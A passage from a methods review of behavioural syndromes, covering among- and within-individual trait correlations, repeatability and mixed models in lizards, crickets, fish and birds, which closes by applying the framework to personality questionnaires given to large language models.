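However, each bird made all its choices in a single session. A bird that was unusually hungry or nervous that morning would probably have stayed that way throughout, and this would appear in the model as a difference between individuals. The thesis therefore describes the differences as short-term and suggests testing whether they persist.

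One possible reason the trade-off did not appear within individuals is that the better feeder stayed in the same place for any one bird, so a trained bird gained no information by waiting. Another is that some "wrong" choices were deliberate checks on the other feeder. Moiron Cacharron thinks there was most likely no within-individual trade-off in this task, and rejects low statistical power as an explanation. But the interval for the within-individual slope is slightly wider than that for the among-individual slope, so a modest trade-off remains possible. A harder task with a penalty for mistakes would be a better test.

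### Correlations that depend on an animal's condition

Some conditions last for weeks, long enough to affect every test in a typical study. Wu, Rutschmann and colleagues (2023) examined one such condition, pregnancy, in common lizards from four sites in the French Massif Central (*Sex- and state-dependent covariation of risk-averse and escape behavior*). Females in this population bear live young after about two months of gestation.

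In the escape test, the researchers put a lizard on a track and tapped it with a paintbrush every second until it ran. They counted the taps, as a measure of immobility, and measured how far it ran. In the hiding test, they tapped the lizard's tail until it fled into a refuge, then timed how long its head took to reappear. Males and pregnant females took each test three times within about 11 days. The females took both tests twice more after giving birth, and 246 newborns also took them twice.

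Wu and colleagues expected lizards that hid for longer to run sooner and further, and they expected pregnancy to weaken or reverse this pattern. In the combined data on adults, both measures of escape were correlated with hiding time among individuals. When they analysed the groups separately, they found significant correlations in pregnant females but not in males, newborns or females that had given birth. The pregnant females that hid longest also stayed still for longer and ran less far. Their explanation is that a female carrying a heavy litter cannot outrun a predator and does better to stay still and hide.

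A correlation that is significant in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ, especially with only 24 males. When Wu and colleagues compared the groups directly, they found no difference between the sexes. Only the correlation between immobility and hiding time was clearly stronger during pregnancy than after it. The evidence on parasites is weaker still. The correlations were not significant in infested females, but only 15 females had mites and 23 had ticks, and infested and uninfested females did not differ when compared directly.

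The change after birth shows that an among-individual correlation can be temporary. The tests covered less than two weeks of a two-month pregnancy, so the model treated the effects of pregnancy as lasting differences. The researchers controlled for the number of days until birth and for the weight of the litter relative to the mother's size, so the correlation does not simply reflect how advanced each pregnancy was. But to find out whether females have a lasting tendency to hide and stay still, a biologist would have to test the same females over several years.

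Han and Dingemanse argued in an opinion article, which reports no new experiments, that diet could have similar effects. Suppose a shortage of protein raises both boldness and aggression in crickets by 2 points. If half the crickets live on protein-poor food throughout a study and the rest get enough protein, the shortage adds 1 to the among-individual covariance. If every cricket instead alternates between the two diets from test to test, the same effect adds 1 to the within-individual covariance. A researcher who controls the food can therefore choose the level at which its effect appears.

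There is good evidence that nutrients affect single behaviours, but the effects differ between species. Han and Dingemanse cite experiments in which male field crickets called more on a diet low in protein and high in carbohydrate, and Mormon crickets ate each other less when they had access to protein. But extra protein and vitamins made female wolf spiders more aggressive, which does not fit easily with Han and Dingemanse's expectation that protein-deprived animals should be more aggressive.

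Han and Dingemanse also predict that diet can change the genetic part of a syndrome. If a gene that affects two behaviours is more active on one diet than on another, the genetic correlation between those behaviours will depend on diet. Males and females may also differ, since they often need different diets to reproduce well. To test this, Han and Dingemanse recommend estimating a separate genetic covariance matrix for each diet. They had little evidence in 2015, and the one study they cite on whether nutrition changes how much individuals differ found no effect.

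Temporary states can also become lasting differences through feedback. Moiron Cacharron reviews several proposals of this kind. In one, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to start another, and starting a fight makes it more likely to win. A small initial advantage could then grow into a stable difference in aggression between animals that began with nearly the same tendencies.

### How often the raw correlation misleads

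A single study can show that among-individual and within-individual correlations sometimes differ, but not how often. Reviews of many studies give a better estimate, although most rely on indirect evidence. The 2011 comparison by Dochtermann, described earlier, supports using raw correlations to predict the direction of a genetic correlation, but it provides little evidence about the among-individual correlation, which also includes lasting environmental effects.

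The 2012 meta-analysis by Garamszegi and colleagues covered only raw correlations. It combined 105 independent estimates, from more than 50 vertebrate species, of correlations between activity, aggression, exploration and risk-taking. The average correlation was 0.26. Studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.20 (interval 0.14 to 0.26).

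An average this low could reflect dilution. Repeatability averaged 0.48 in the studies that reported it. If momentary changes in the behaviours were unrelated, a raw correlation of 0.20 would correspond to an among-individual correlation of about 0.42. Most studies were also too small to detect a raw correlation of 0.20, which takes 198 animals for 80% power. The average sample was 45, and only one publication exceeded 198. Garamszegi and colleagues estimate that between 19% and 25% of the studies may have wrongly concluded that two behaviours were unrelated.

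If momentary changes in two behaviours are unrelated, their raw correlation should approach zero as repeatability does. The dispute over the gambit had left open whether this happens, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Ignoring signs, the average raw correlation was 0.30, and it rose by 0.21 for each unit of repeatability. Extending that trend from the average repeatability of 0.48 to zero gives 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.21, or about 0.20. This suggests that momentary changes are often correlated, but it is only weak evidence against the gambit because ignoring signs inflates the estimate. Even if the true correlation is zero, samples of 45 animals produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.12.

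In the meta-analysis, correlations were also stronger when researchers tested both behaviours in the same place, which could mean that local conditions affected both scores. The time between the tests made no detectable difference, although correlations should weaken as the gap grows if passing states are a major source of raw correlations. Both comparisons are between studies that also differ in species and methods, so neither settles how much local conditions or passing states contribute to raw correlations.

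In 2017, Brommer and Class made the most direct test of whether raw correlations between behaviours reflect among-individual ones. In *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes*, they collected 109 published cases, from 30 studies of 22 species, in which researchers had estimated both correlations for the same two behaviours. On average, the raw correlation was a reasonable guide to the sign and size of the among-individual one, although they had expected it to be too weak. They concluded that most of the syndromes reported until then had probably been characterised fairly well, but that this does not justify using the raw correlation in any particular study.

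At the average repeatability of behaviour, the raw correlation can match the among-individual correlation only if the within-individual correlation is similar. So if the gambit usually succeeds, it is probably because the among-individual and within-individual correlations tend to agree, not because momentary changes in the behaviours are unrelated. Hormones could produce this agreement. If a hormone increases both boldness and aggression, and its level varies both between animals and from day to day, it will make both correlations more positive. Cheverud made a similar argument about genes and environment.

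Some of the agreement may come from chance errors that the two estimates share because they come from the same animals. In studies that each test 50 animals three times, with a repeatability of 0.37 for both behaviours and no true correlation at either level, the estimated raw and among-individual correlations would still have the same sign about 77% of the time. A stronger test would estimate the two correlations from different sets of animals in the same population.

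The clearest exceptions, such as the great tits and white-footed mice described earlier, often involve a possible trade-off. The gambit may therefore be safer for pairs such as boldness and aggression than for traits that compete for time or energy. But it can also fail for boldness, as it did for nest defence in the tawny owls.

### What a syndrome means for evolution

Mistaking a raw correlation for a syndrome can also lead to wrong predictions about evolution. Suppose conditions change to favour fish that are bold but not aggressive. If the same genes increase both behaviours, selection for bold fish will also tend to make the population more aggressive, which slows its adaptation. If the two behaviours are correlated only because hungry fish show more of both, the correlation will not slow adaptation.

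Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, estimated how much genetic correlations between behaviours limit evolution. Their measure, autonomy, compares a population's ability to respond to selection with what it would be if its traits were genetically uncorrelated. For example, if boldness and aggression have a genetic correlation of 0.5, only 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the genetic variance in boldness is independent of aggression. If selection favours bolder fish but no change in aggression, boldness can then evolve only 75% as fast as it otherwise would. They averaged this ratio over all possible directions of selection. An autonomy of 1 means that correlations impose no limit, and 0 means that the population cannot evolve in at least one direction.

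One analysis used 35 matrices of genetic variances and covariances from 15 studies, covering animals from water fleas to bighorn sheep. Chance correlations in a small sample lower the estimate of autonomy even if the true correlations are zero. To allow for this, the analysis simulated 1,000 matrices without true correlations for each real one and divided the original estimate by the simulated average. For one stickleback population, this changed the estimate from 0.455 to 0.455/0.939 = 0.485.

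The average autonomy was 0.67 (standard error 0.08), meaning that genetic correlations between behaviours reduced the ability to respond to selection by about a third. Dochtermann and Dingemanse calculated values of 0.87 for body measurements and 0.82 for life-history traits, which would mean reductions of 13% and 18%. The comparison is rough because they derived those two values from average published correlations, not from full matrices. The interval for behaviour also runs from about 0.49 to 0.85, so behaviour may be no more constrained than life history.

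How long such a limit lasts depends on what causes the genetic correlation. The link is hard to break if single genes affect both behaviours, but it can disappear within a few generations of a change in selection if past selection favoured certain combinations of separate genes. Researchers could distinguish these causes by breeding from animals with an unusual combination of behaviours, such as those that are aggressive but shy, and seeing whether that combination becomes more common. In sticklebacks, behavioural correlations are stronger in populations that live with predatory fish and can change quickly when predation does, which suggests that at least some of these links are not permanent.

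A raw correlation could give a badly wrong estimate of the limit. If the genetic correlation between boldness and aggression is 0.7 but the raw correlation is 0.2, a biologist who uses the raw value will conclude that 96% of the variance in boldness can evolve independently of aggression, when the correct figure is 51%.

### What researchers do in practice

Despite these risks, single measurements remain common. In the survey by Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 31% of the respondents who had published on animal personality said they had used only one measurement of a behaviour per individual. The respondents were volunteers, so the true share may differ.

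In another 27% of answers, respondents agreed that studying differences between individuals requires repeated measurements, but thought single measurements were acceptable if the behaviour was known to be repeatable. This helps to explain the use of single measurements, but Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues object that they are acceptable only if repeatability is 1, citing *On the usage of single measurements in behavioural ecology research* (2018).

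Researchers who repeat their measurements often interpret repeatability differently. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues reviewed 88 articles from 2015 to 2019 that estimated the repeatability of behaviour. Of the 84 with a clear interpretation, 70% took repeatability to describe both differences between individuals and the flexibility of each individual, 25% only flexibility, and 5% only differences between individuals. The review left out articles that did not estimate repeatability, so it cannot show how much of the field relies on single tests.

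Seventeen of the articles interpreted a difference in repeatability between groups, but only eight of those reported both the among-individual and the within-individual variance. Without both, a reader cannot tell which variance differed. In the lizard study, males and females had similar repeatabilities for immobility and hiding time, even though females varied more from test to test in both behaviours.

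## What each level can still hide, 2015 to 2026

The pregnant lizards showed that a temporary condition can look like an individual difference in a two-level model if it outlasts the study. The effect of where an animal lives can also look like an individual difference.

### Surroundings that look like dispositions

Pseudo-repeatability occurs when animals seem consistent only because each one always faces the same surroundings. In the earlier example with two matrices, boldness and aggression had an among-individual correlation of −0.5. Suppose half of those fish live among dense plants, which raise both behaviours by 2 points, and the other half live in open water, which lowers both by 2 points. Habitat then adds 4 to each behaviour's variance and 4 to their covariance.

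If the biologist tests every fish at home, all of this goes into the matrix for individuals. The variances rise from 4 and 9 to 8 and 13, and the covariance rises from −3 to 1, so the among-individual correlation becomes 1/√(8 × 13), or about 0.10. A clear negative syndrome now looks like a weak positive one, and more tests at home would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

If the biologist instead tests each fish in a randomly chosen habitat every time, the effect of habitat goes into the residual matrix. The among-individual correlation stays at −0.5, and the residual correlation rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. Adding the habitat of each test to the model brings the residual correlation back to 0.5. The biologist could also add habitat to the model without moving any fish, but this would remove any lasting differences between fish from different habitats. It would not work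 if every fish had its own territory, because the model could not separate the effect of territory from that of the individual.

Biologists have measured the size of this problem in wild field crickets, which live in burrows. They recorded flight initiation distance, which is how close a threat comes before the cricket flees. They carried some adults from burrow to burrow, tested others at burrows the crickets had moved to on their own, and kept a third group at one burrow.

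| Adult crickets | Variance due to individual | Variance due to burrow |
|---|---|---|
| Carried between burrows | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Moving naturally | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| Kept at one burrow | 31.1% | Not separable |

The two shares add up to 26.5% for the carried crickets and 27.5% for those moving naturally. Both totals are fairly close to the 31.1% for stationary crickets, as expected if the burrow's effect had been counted as a difference between individuals. Testing each cricket at a single burrow raised repeatability by more than three quarters.

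Carrying an animal to a new place could distort the results, for instance if some individuals react badly to handling. The crickets the researchers carried did not detectably differ from the others in average behaviour or variance. Juveniles do not change burrows by themselves, so carrying them was the only way to separate individual differences from the effects of the burrow. In juveniles, individual differences explained 10.0% of the variance and burrows explained 6.0%.

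The cricket experiment covered one behaviour, so it cannot show how much burrows would change a correlation. A model of two behaviours would need a third covariance matrix, for burrows, alongside those for individuals and residuals.

Moving animals removes the effect of their present surroundings, but not the lasting effects of a poor diet during growth. Whether present surroundings should count as part of an individual difference depends partly on definition. According to Wilson, some researchers treat repeatability as a property of a data set, whatever the mechanism behind it, while others want to isolate "intrinsic" or permanent differences, a narrower aim than the traditional one. A biologist can use the higher estimate, which includes the effect of present surroundings, to predict how a cricket will behave at its usual burrow, but needs the lower one to make a claim about the cricket's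 disposition.

### States that last for weeks

Moving an animal does not help if the temporary influence is inside it, such as an infection or a breeding condition. To separate such slow states from lasting differences, researchers have to test the same animals in several periods that are far enough apart for the states to change. Araya Ajoy (2015), in *Multi-level variation in labile characters*, calls each animal's set of tests within one period a "series" and adds a level for it to the model:

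score = population mean + individual value + series value + residual

The individual value stays the same in all periods, the series value stays the same within one period, and the residual changes with every test. With two behaviours, each of the three levels has its own covariance matrix. Suppose a population of fish has these true values:

| Level | Variance of boldness | Variance of aggression | Covariance | Correlation |
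|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Series | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A biologist who runs all the tests within one fortnight cannot distinguish individual values from series values. The estimated among-individual variance is 3 + 3 = 6 for each behaviour, the covariance is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, and the correlation is 3/6 = 0.5. If the biologist tests the fish again in other seasons and includes the series level, the among-individual correlation falls to 0.2. Most of the apparent syndrome came from a state that lasted for weeks and affected both behaviours.

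Testing in several periods is not enough if the model still has only two levels. Suppose each fish takes three tests in each of two periods. Each test can be compared with five others from the same fish, two of which come from the same period. Two fifths of the series variance and covariance therefore remain in the among-individual matrix, and the estimated correlation is (0.6 + 0.96)/(3 + 1.2), or about 0.37.

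Araya Ajoy illustrates the problem for a single behaviour with simulated data on 120 squid, each tested four times in each of four months. In the full model, the individual, series and residual variances were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.31. Leaving out the series level doubled the residual variance to 0.63, because most of each squid's tests came from different months. Leaving out the individual level, which imitates a study with only one series per animal, gave a series variance of 0.62. So without a series level, the schedule of tests mainly determines whether slow states are counted in the residual variance as momentary variation, as mostly happens in a long study, or in the individual variance as lasting differences, as happens in a short one.

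The added level requires a lot of data. The squid model also included differences among animals in their response to predation risk, and Araya Ajoy's simulations of such models suggest that precise estimates can require about 2,000 observations of more than 50 individuals. Few studies of wild animals have nearly that much data.

Animals differ in how much slowly changing states affect their behaviour. *Assessing short- and long-term repeatability and stability of personality* describes tests of captive female zebra finches in two sessions seven months apart. Exploration and struggling rate were both repeatable in the short term, but only exploration was repeatable over the seven months. A correlation among birds between struggling rate and another behaviour in one session would therefore be unlikely to reflect a lasting disposition. Captive-bred sheepshead swordtails, by contrast, behaved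 repeatably whether tests were four or 56 days apart.

Slow states do not always create a misleading correlation. A study in Araya Ajoy's thesis compared territorial aggression in wild great tits in Bavaria between egg-laying and incubation. The among-individual correlation between calling and approaching an intruder was 0.67 during laying and 0.53 during incubation, but only 0.32 or 0.34 between calling in one stage and approaching in the other. At first sight, about half of the link seems to have been temporary.

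However, birds kept only part of their tendency to call or approach from laying to incubation. The among-individual correlation between the two stages was 0.58 for calling and 0.51 for approaching. The stable parts of the two behaviours therefore had a correlation of roughly 0.33/√(0.58 × 0.51), or about 0.6. This is the same as the average within one stage, so the stable parts were about as tightly linked as the parts that changed. The intervals around all these estimates are wide, so the match may be partly due to chance.

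The model with series also assumes that individuals differ by the same amount throughout the study. *Time-specific convergence and divergence in individual differences in behavior* (Stamps and Biro, 2023) reviews reasons to doubt this. Animals that react very differently to a new stimulus often become more alike as they get used to it. Differences in skill can grow, as they did among advanced chess players, whose rankings moved apart over decades even among those who had played the same number of games. An among-individual variance, and any correlation based on it, may therefore apply only to the period in which researchers measured it.

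### Correlations that change with conditions

Even without slow states, an among-individual correlation can depend on the conditions of the test. Earlier, the fish had individual slopes for boldness against temperature, which made repeatability vary with temperature. If both behaviours have such slopes, the correlation between them varies too. The model gives each fish four values:

boldness = mean response + a + b × temperature + residual

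aggression = mean response + c + d × temperature + residual

Temperature is the difference from the average, in degrees. The values a and c describe how far the fish departs from the population's mean boldness and aggression at the average temperature, and b and d describe how far its responses to warming depart from the mean response. Mitchell and Houslay (2020), in *Context-dependent trait covariances*, give the covariance between two behaviours in such a model. With x as the temperature, it is:

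among-individual covariance at x = cov(a, c) + [cov(a, d) + cov(b, c)] × x + cov(b, d) × x²

The variance of boldness at x is var(a) + 2cov(a, b) × x + var(b) × x², and the variance of aggression has the same form. Suppose a and c have variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of −3, as before, and both slopes have a variance of 1. Fish that are bolder at the average temperature tend to become more aggressive relative to other fish as the water warms, and fish that are more aggressive there tend to become relatively bolder, so cov(a, d) and cov(b, c) are both 1. If the remaining covariances are zero, the among-individual covariance is −3 + 2x.

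| Temperature | Variance of boldness | Variance of aggression | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees below average | 8 | 13 | −7 | −0.69 |
| Average | 4 | 9 | −3 | −0.50 |
| 2 degrees above average | 8 | 13 | 1 | 0.10 |

A two-level model fitted to tests at random temperatures would give a correlation of about −0.5, which is correct at the average temperature but wrong for a population in warm water. Even a model with slopes usually reports the correlation between a and c, which depends on where the researcher sets the zero. Mitchell and Houslay note that the average is not always the best place for it. In a test with a new object, for example, the first trial may be the best measure of boldness, because the object is no longer new in later trials.

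When studying only a few distinct environments, researchers can instead treat boldness in each as a separate behaviour and estimate all the correlations directly. With two environments, this is mathematically equivalent to the model with slopes. Mitchell and Houslay cite a study that used this approach on guppies with and without simulated predators. For some movement behaviours, the among-individual correlation between the two conditions was as low as 0.42, so the guppies' rank order changed considerably. Yet the variances and covariances of the behaviours stayed largely the same. A population can therefore keep its syndrome while individuals change rank within it, so a stable correlation is not enough to show that individuals have stable dispositions.

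In blue tits, the syndrome itself changed with age. Docility and breathing rate during handling were correlated among nestlings but not among adults.

### Zebrafish in clear and turbid water

Singh and Bhat (2026), in *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish*, tested whether a change in the environment could alter a syndrome. They kept wild-caught adult fish for 30 days in either clear water or water clouded with clay, leaving 42 fish in each group. They then tested every fish in both kinds of water on one day and repeated the tests after a gap of two days.

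In each test, the fish first had up to five minutes to leave a chamber full of plants. Its boldness score was the time it took, so shyer fish scored higher. The researchers then measured activity by counting the squares of an open area it visited in each of two minutes, and aggression by counting its strikes at a mirror. They used a model with separate averages and slopes for each fish and separate covariance matrices for the two groups.

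A month in turbid water had no detectable effect on average behaviour. The correlations looked different in the two groups. The table shows those whose intervals excluded zero:

| Group | Behaviours | Level | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in clear water | Activity and time to emerge | Among-individual | −0.38 (−0.72 to −0.07) |
| Kept in clear water | Activity and time to emerge | Within-individual | −0.19 (−0.34 to −0.02) |
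| Kept in turbid water | Aggression and time to emerge | Within-individual | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.43) |

Among the fish from clear water, more active individuals emerged sooner, the usual link between activity and boldness. The fish from turbid water showed no clear syndrome. Within individuals, a fish struck the mirror more often than usual when it had been slower than usual to emerge. Singh and Bhat describe this as a positive link between aggression and boldness, but their boldness score is the time taken to emerge, so a higher score means a less bold fish.

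Another estimate suggests that the syndrome may have weakened when the water changed. In the group from clear water, activity was positively correlated with the slope of emergence time against turbidity (0.38, interval 0.05 to 0.70). If the model used clear water as its zero for individual differences, as it did for the average effects, the correlation of −0.38 describes the fish in clear water. In turbid water, the more active fish emerged ahead of the others by a smaller margin. In Mitchell and Houslay's formula, this positive association with the slope brings the negative covariance closer to zero.

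Singh and Bhat's data are compatible with their conclusion that syndromes depend on the environment, but do not establish it. As with the lizards, a clear correlation in only one group is weak evidence of a difference between groups, and they did not directly compare the groups' among-individual correlations. Each fish was also tested in its familiar water first, so the effect of changing the water cannot be separated from the effect of a second test on the same day.

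In 46% of the boldness tests, the fish did not emerge within five minutes, so it received the maximum score and the researchers moved it with a net. The model includes a term for this, but staying in the chamber is itself a sign of shyness, so the term removes much of the difference between shy and bold fish that the study set out to measure.

The among-individual estimates may also include the effects of slow-changing states and shared surroundings. All four tests of a fish took place within a few days, so a state that lasted a week would look like an individual difference. Each group came from only two tanks, and the researchers could not account for tank because the software failed to fit a model that included it. If something in one tank made its fish both more active and bolder, that would also look like a syndrome.

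Singh and Bhat also report that the repeatability of boldness across the two kinds of water was 0.75 in fish from clear water and 0.36 in fish from turbid water. They interpret the lower figure as greater flexibility, but it could also mean that the fish from turbid water differed less from one another in boldness. To distinguish these explanations, Royauté and Dochtermann (2021), in *Comparing ecological and evolutionary variability within datasets*, recommend estimating the among-individual and within-individual variances for each group in one model and calculating an interval for the difference between groups.

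### Lasting differences inside the residual

The mistakes so far mostly involve taking temporary effects for lasting ones. Lasting differences can also be taken for temporary ones, because how much an animal varies may itself be a lasting trait. Suppose two fish both have an average boldness of 6, but one always scores 5 or 7 and the other always scores 1 or 11. Their variances are 1 and 25. An ordinary mixed model assumes that all fish have the same residual variance and would estimate it at about 13, which doesn't describe either fish.

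O’Dea, Noble and Nakagawa (2020), in *Unifying individual differences in personality, predictability, and plasticity*, explain how to estimate such differences with a double-hierarchical model. Its first equation is the usual one for average behaviour. The second describes the spread around that average:

log of residual variance = population average + individual deviation

The logarithm keeps the variance positive. O'Dea and colleagues call individual differences in this variance "predictability", a third kind of difference alongside personality (the average) and plasticity (the slope). Researchers can add predictors such as sex and age to either equation. The individual deviations in the two equations can covary, so researchers can test whether bolder fish are also more erratic. With two behaviours, they can also test whether fish that are erratic in boldness are erratic in aggression,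 an among-individual correlation that a two-level model would leave hidden in the residuals.

To find out how common such differences are, Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro (2021), in *Understanding the unexplained*, reanalysed 39 data sets on behaviour and physiology, each with at least 20 individuals measured at least five times. After removing the effects of known conditions and individual slopes, they calculated how much the residual standard deviation varied among individuals, as a proportion of its average.

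The overall figure across 64 estimates was 0.26, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.31. At that value, an individual one standard deviation above average in variability has a residual standard deviation about 1.7 times as large as one equally far below, and a residual variance about 2.8 times as large. The estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.76, and many of those below 0.25 would be hard to distinguish from no difference. The average was 0.27 for behaviour and 0.17 for physiology, but the interval for the difference included zero.

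Mitchell and colleagues expected larger differences in field studies, where animals meet more varied, unrecorded conditions. They found the reverse, with field estimates about 43% lower than laboratory ones. They attribute this to uncontrolled conditions adding a similar amount of variance to every animal. If two fish have residual variances of 4 and 16 in the laboratory, the second has twice the standard deviation of the first. Adding 20 to both variances gives 24 and 36, and the ratio of standard deviations falls to about 1.2. Field studies also tended to use different tests, which could account for some of the gap.

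These averages are only a rough guide, because Mitchell and colleagues collected the data sets informally over five years instead of through a systematic search. An animal can also seem erratic because it responds strongly to something nobody recorded. If one fish reacts to small changes in temperature and another ignores them, a model without temperature will make the first look less predictable. Araya Ajoy therefore suggests looking for missing influences when individuals differ in residual variance, before concluding that some are inherently more variable.

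### Several repeatabilities from the same data

Once a model has more than two sources of variance, it no longer gives a single repeatability. The 2025 review by Nakagawa and colleagues sorts the possible ratios by which variances they include. For the fish with slow states, the individual, series and residual variances of boldness were 3, 3 and 8. They give four defensible-looking answers to the question of how stable boldness is:

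| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted (lasting differences out of all variance) | 3/14 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted (series variance left out) | 3/11 | 0.27 |
| Multi-cluster (lasting differences and series together) | 6/14 | 0.43 |
| Repeatability of a fish's average from one series to another | 3/6 | 0.50 |

The first ratio is Araya Ajoy's long-term repeatability (0.32 in the simulated squid), and the third is the short-term repeatability (0.67). The fourth is high because it leaves out the variation between tests within a series, so it applies to a fish's true average in each period and not to any single score.

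Nakagawa and colleagues recommend the adjusted ratio when the extra variance is an artefact of the study, such as differences between observers. The adjusted ratio would be misleading in this example, because a fish's state during a given fortnight is a real part of its behaviour. They recommend the multi-cluster ratio only when one grouping lies entirely within another, as series do within individuals.

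Fixed effects raise the same question. In an earlier example, temperature accounted for 4 of the 9 units of residual variance in boldness, and individual differences had a variance of 4. With temperature in the model, the adjusted repeatability is 4/(4 + 5) = 0.44, while the unadjusted one is 4/13 = 0.31. The adjusted figure describes how consistently fish differ at one temperature. One reason to use it, given in *Context dependency of trait repeatability and its relevance for management and conservation*, is that unadjusted repeatability falls if all fish become bolder by the same amount, even though the differences between them have not changed. But the unadjusted figure is the better guide to how much we can learn about a fish from one score on an ordinary day.

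Many researchers make this choice without noticing. Standard software reports the variances of random effects but not of fixed effects, so the ratio they calculate from its output is usually the adjusted one. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report every variance component, so that readers can calculate the ratio that suits their question. Readers interested in correlations would also need the covariances at every level.

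## Trait correlations across the prompts of language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who study language models also measure traits repeatedly. They give a model many prompts, score its responses on two traits, such as agreeableness and flattery, and correlate the scores. If each model counts as an individual, a positive among-individual correlation means that models that are more agreeable on average also flatter users more on average. A positive within-individual correlation means that prompts that make a model more agreeable than usual also tend to make it flatter users more than usual. A raw correlation across many models and prompts mixes the two, as it does for fish.

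A fish can arrive at a test hungry, but a model that receives each prompt separately carries nothing over from the last one, so its temporary state comes mostly from the prompt. A prompt that tells the model to answer as someone shy and quarrelsome can lower its extraversion and agreeableness together, much as hunger can raise a fish's boldness and aggression together. One model can also play many characters, so, unlike with fish, the individual could be either the model or the character.

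### One model under 1,250 prompts

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality tests to 18 models. They measured the "Big Five" human personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) with two questionnaires, one of 300 items and one of 44. Each item is a statement, such as "I am the life of the party", which the model rates from 1 to 5. Another 11 scales covered related matters such as aggression, mood and creativity. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in 2025.

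The researchers recorded each model's most probable rating, so repeating an identical prompt would have added no information. Instead, they varied the text around each item, combining 50 short biographies with five introductory phrases and five versions of the rating instructions to make 1,250 profiles. One biography reads in part, "I'm allergic to peanuts. I'll one day own a ferret." Every model answered every item under every profile. Because the profiles recurred across questionnaires, the researchers could pair a profile's score on one with its score on another.

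They then calculated correlations over the 1,250 pairs, separately for each model. The table shows some of the results. "Base" models have learned only to continue text, while "instruction-tuned" models have had further training to follow requests.

| Model | Type | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits, two questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.46 |
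| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The values are averages over the five traits, and those for different traits use absolute values. Psychologists want two questionnaires' scores for the same trait to correlate highly, and scores for different traits to correlate clearly less. Scores also correlated with the other scales in ways familiar from research on people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that the tests were reliable and valid for some models, especially larger instruction-tuned ones.

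If the model is the individual, each row of the table describes only one individual. GPT-4o has a single long-run average on each questionnaire, so there is no among-individual covariance, and the whole correlation of 0.90 is within-individual. This means the profiles that raise GPT-4o's extraversion on one questionnaire also raise it on the other. We can't infer from the correlation whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than Llama 2-Chat, or whether the two questionnaires would rank the models in the same order.

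This kind of validity test can count stability against a model. If a model gave the same ratings under all 1,250 profiles, its scores would have no variance, and researchers could not calculate a correlation. One version of Flan-PaLM gave the same rating every time on two items, which the researchers had to remove before calculating reliability, although a biologist would regard the answers as perfectly consistent. The near-zero correlations in base models show that the profiles had little common effect on the two questionnaires, but they do not measure lasting differences between models, because they do not depend on each model's average.

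Researchers have to compare models' averages to find out whether the two questionnaires show the same differences between models. The three sizes of Flan-PaLM suggest that the questionnaires may agree much less between models than across prompts within a model. Median agreeableness on the shorter questionnaire rose from 3.33 in the smallest model to 3.67 and then 3.89 in the largest, but it did not rise noticeably on the longer one. Within each of these models, however, the two questionnaires had an average correlation of at least 0.69. Three models from one family are far too few to estimate an among-model correlation, but they illustrate why a strong correlation across prompts cannot be used in its place.

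### The persona as the individual

Serapio-García and colleagues describe their method as simulating "population variance", with each profile as a simulated participant. This treats the persona, the character that the model plays, as the individual. One biography includes the sentences "I'm usually very shy" and "I have trouble getting along with family." If it lowers both extraversion and agreeableness, it changes the model temporarily but makes one persona lastingly different from the others. The same covariance is therefore within-individual if the model is treated as the individual, and among-individual if the persona is.

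The second reading makes sense when researchers use a model to stand in for a group of survey respondents. But the study's 1,250 profiles come from only 50 personas, because each biography appears with 25 combinations of phrases and rating instructions. This is like testing 50 fish 25 times each. A raw correlation over all 1,250 profiles therefore still mixes differences between personas with changes caused by wording.

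Suppose the biographies account for 40% of the variance in each of two traits and the wording accounts for the rest. If the among-persona correlation is 0.2 and the correlation due to wording is 0.7, the raw correlation is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.50, most of which comes from the wording. The wording could have this effect because the researchers matched the five versions of the rating instructions across questionnaires, so a version that shifts the ratings on one may also shift them on another. The researchers have released their data, and a multivariate mixed model grouped by biography could estimate the two correlations separately.

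The repetition also makes the results look more precise than they are. The study reports correlations above 0.09 as statistically significant, based on 1,250 observations. If the wording made no difference, there would be only 50 independent observations, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. Even 50 is slightly too many, because two of the biographies describe someone named Tom who loves pizza and two describe a widow who wants to be a famous photographer. Serapio-García and colleagues cite the duplication of personas as one reason for not relying on factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that vary together, but the duplication also affects their correlations.

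A further experiment tested whether questionnaire scores predict what a model writes. The researchers added adjectives to the biographies to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels, which for extraversion ranged from "extremely introverted" to "extremely extraverted". Four models answered the longer questionnaire and wrote social media posts under the 2,250 prompts, and a separate program estimated personality from the posts. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.67, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

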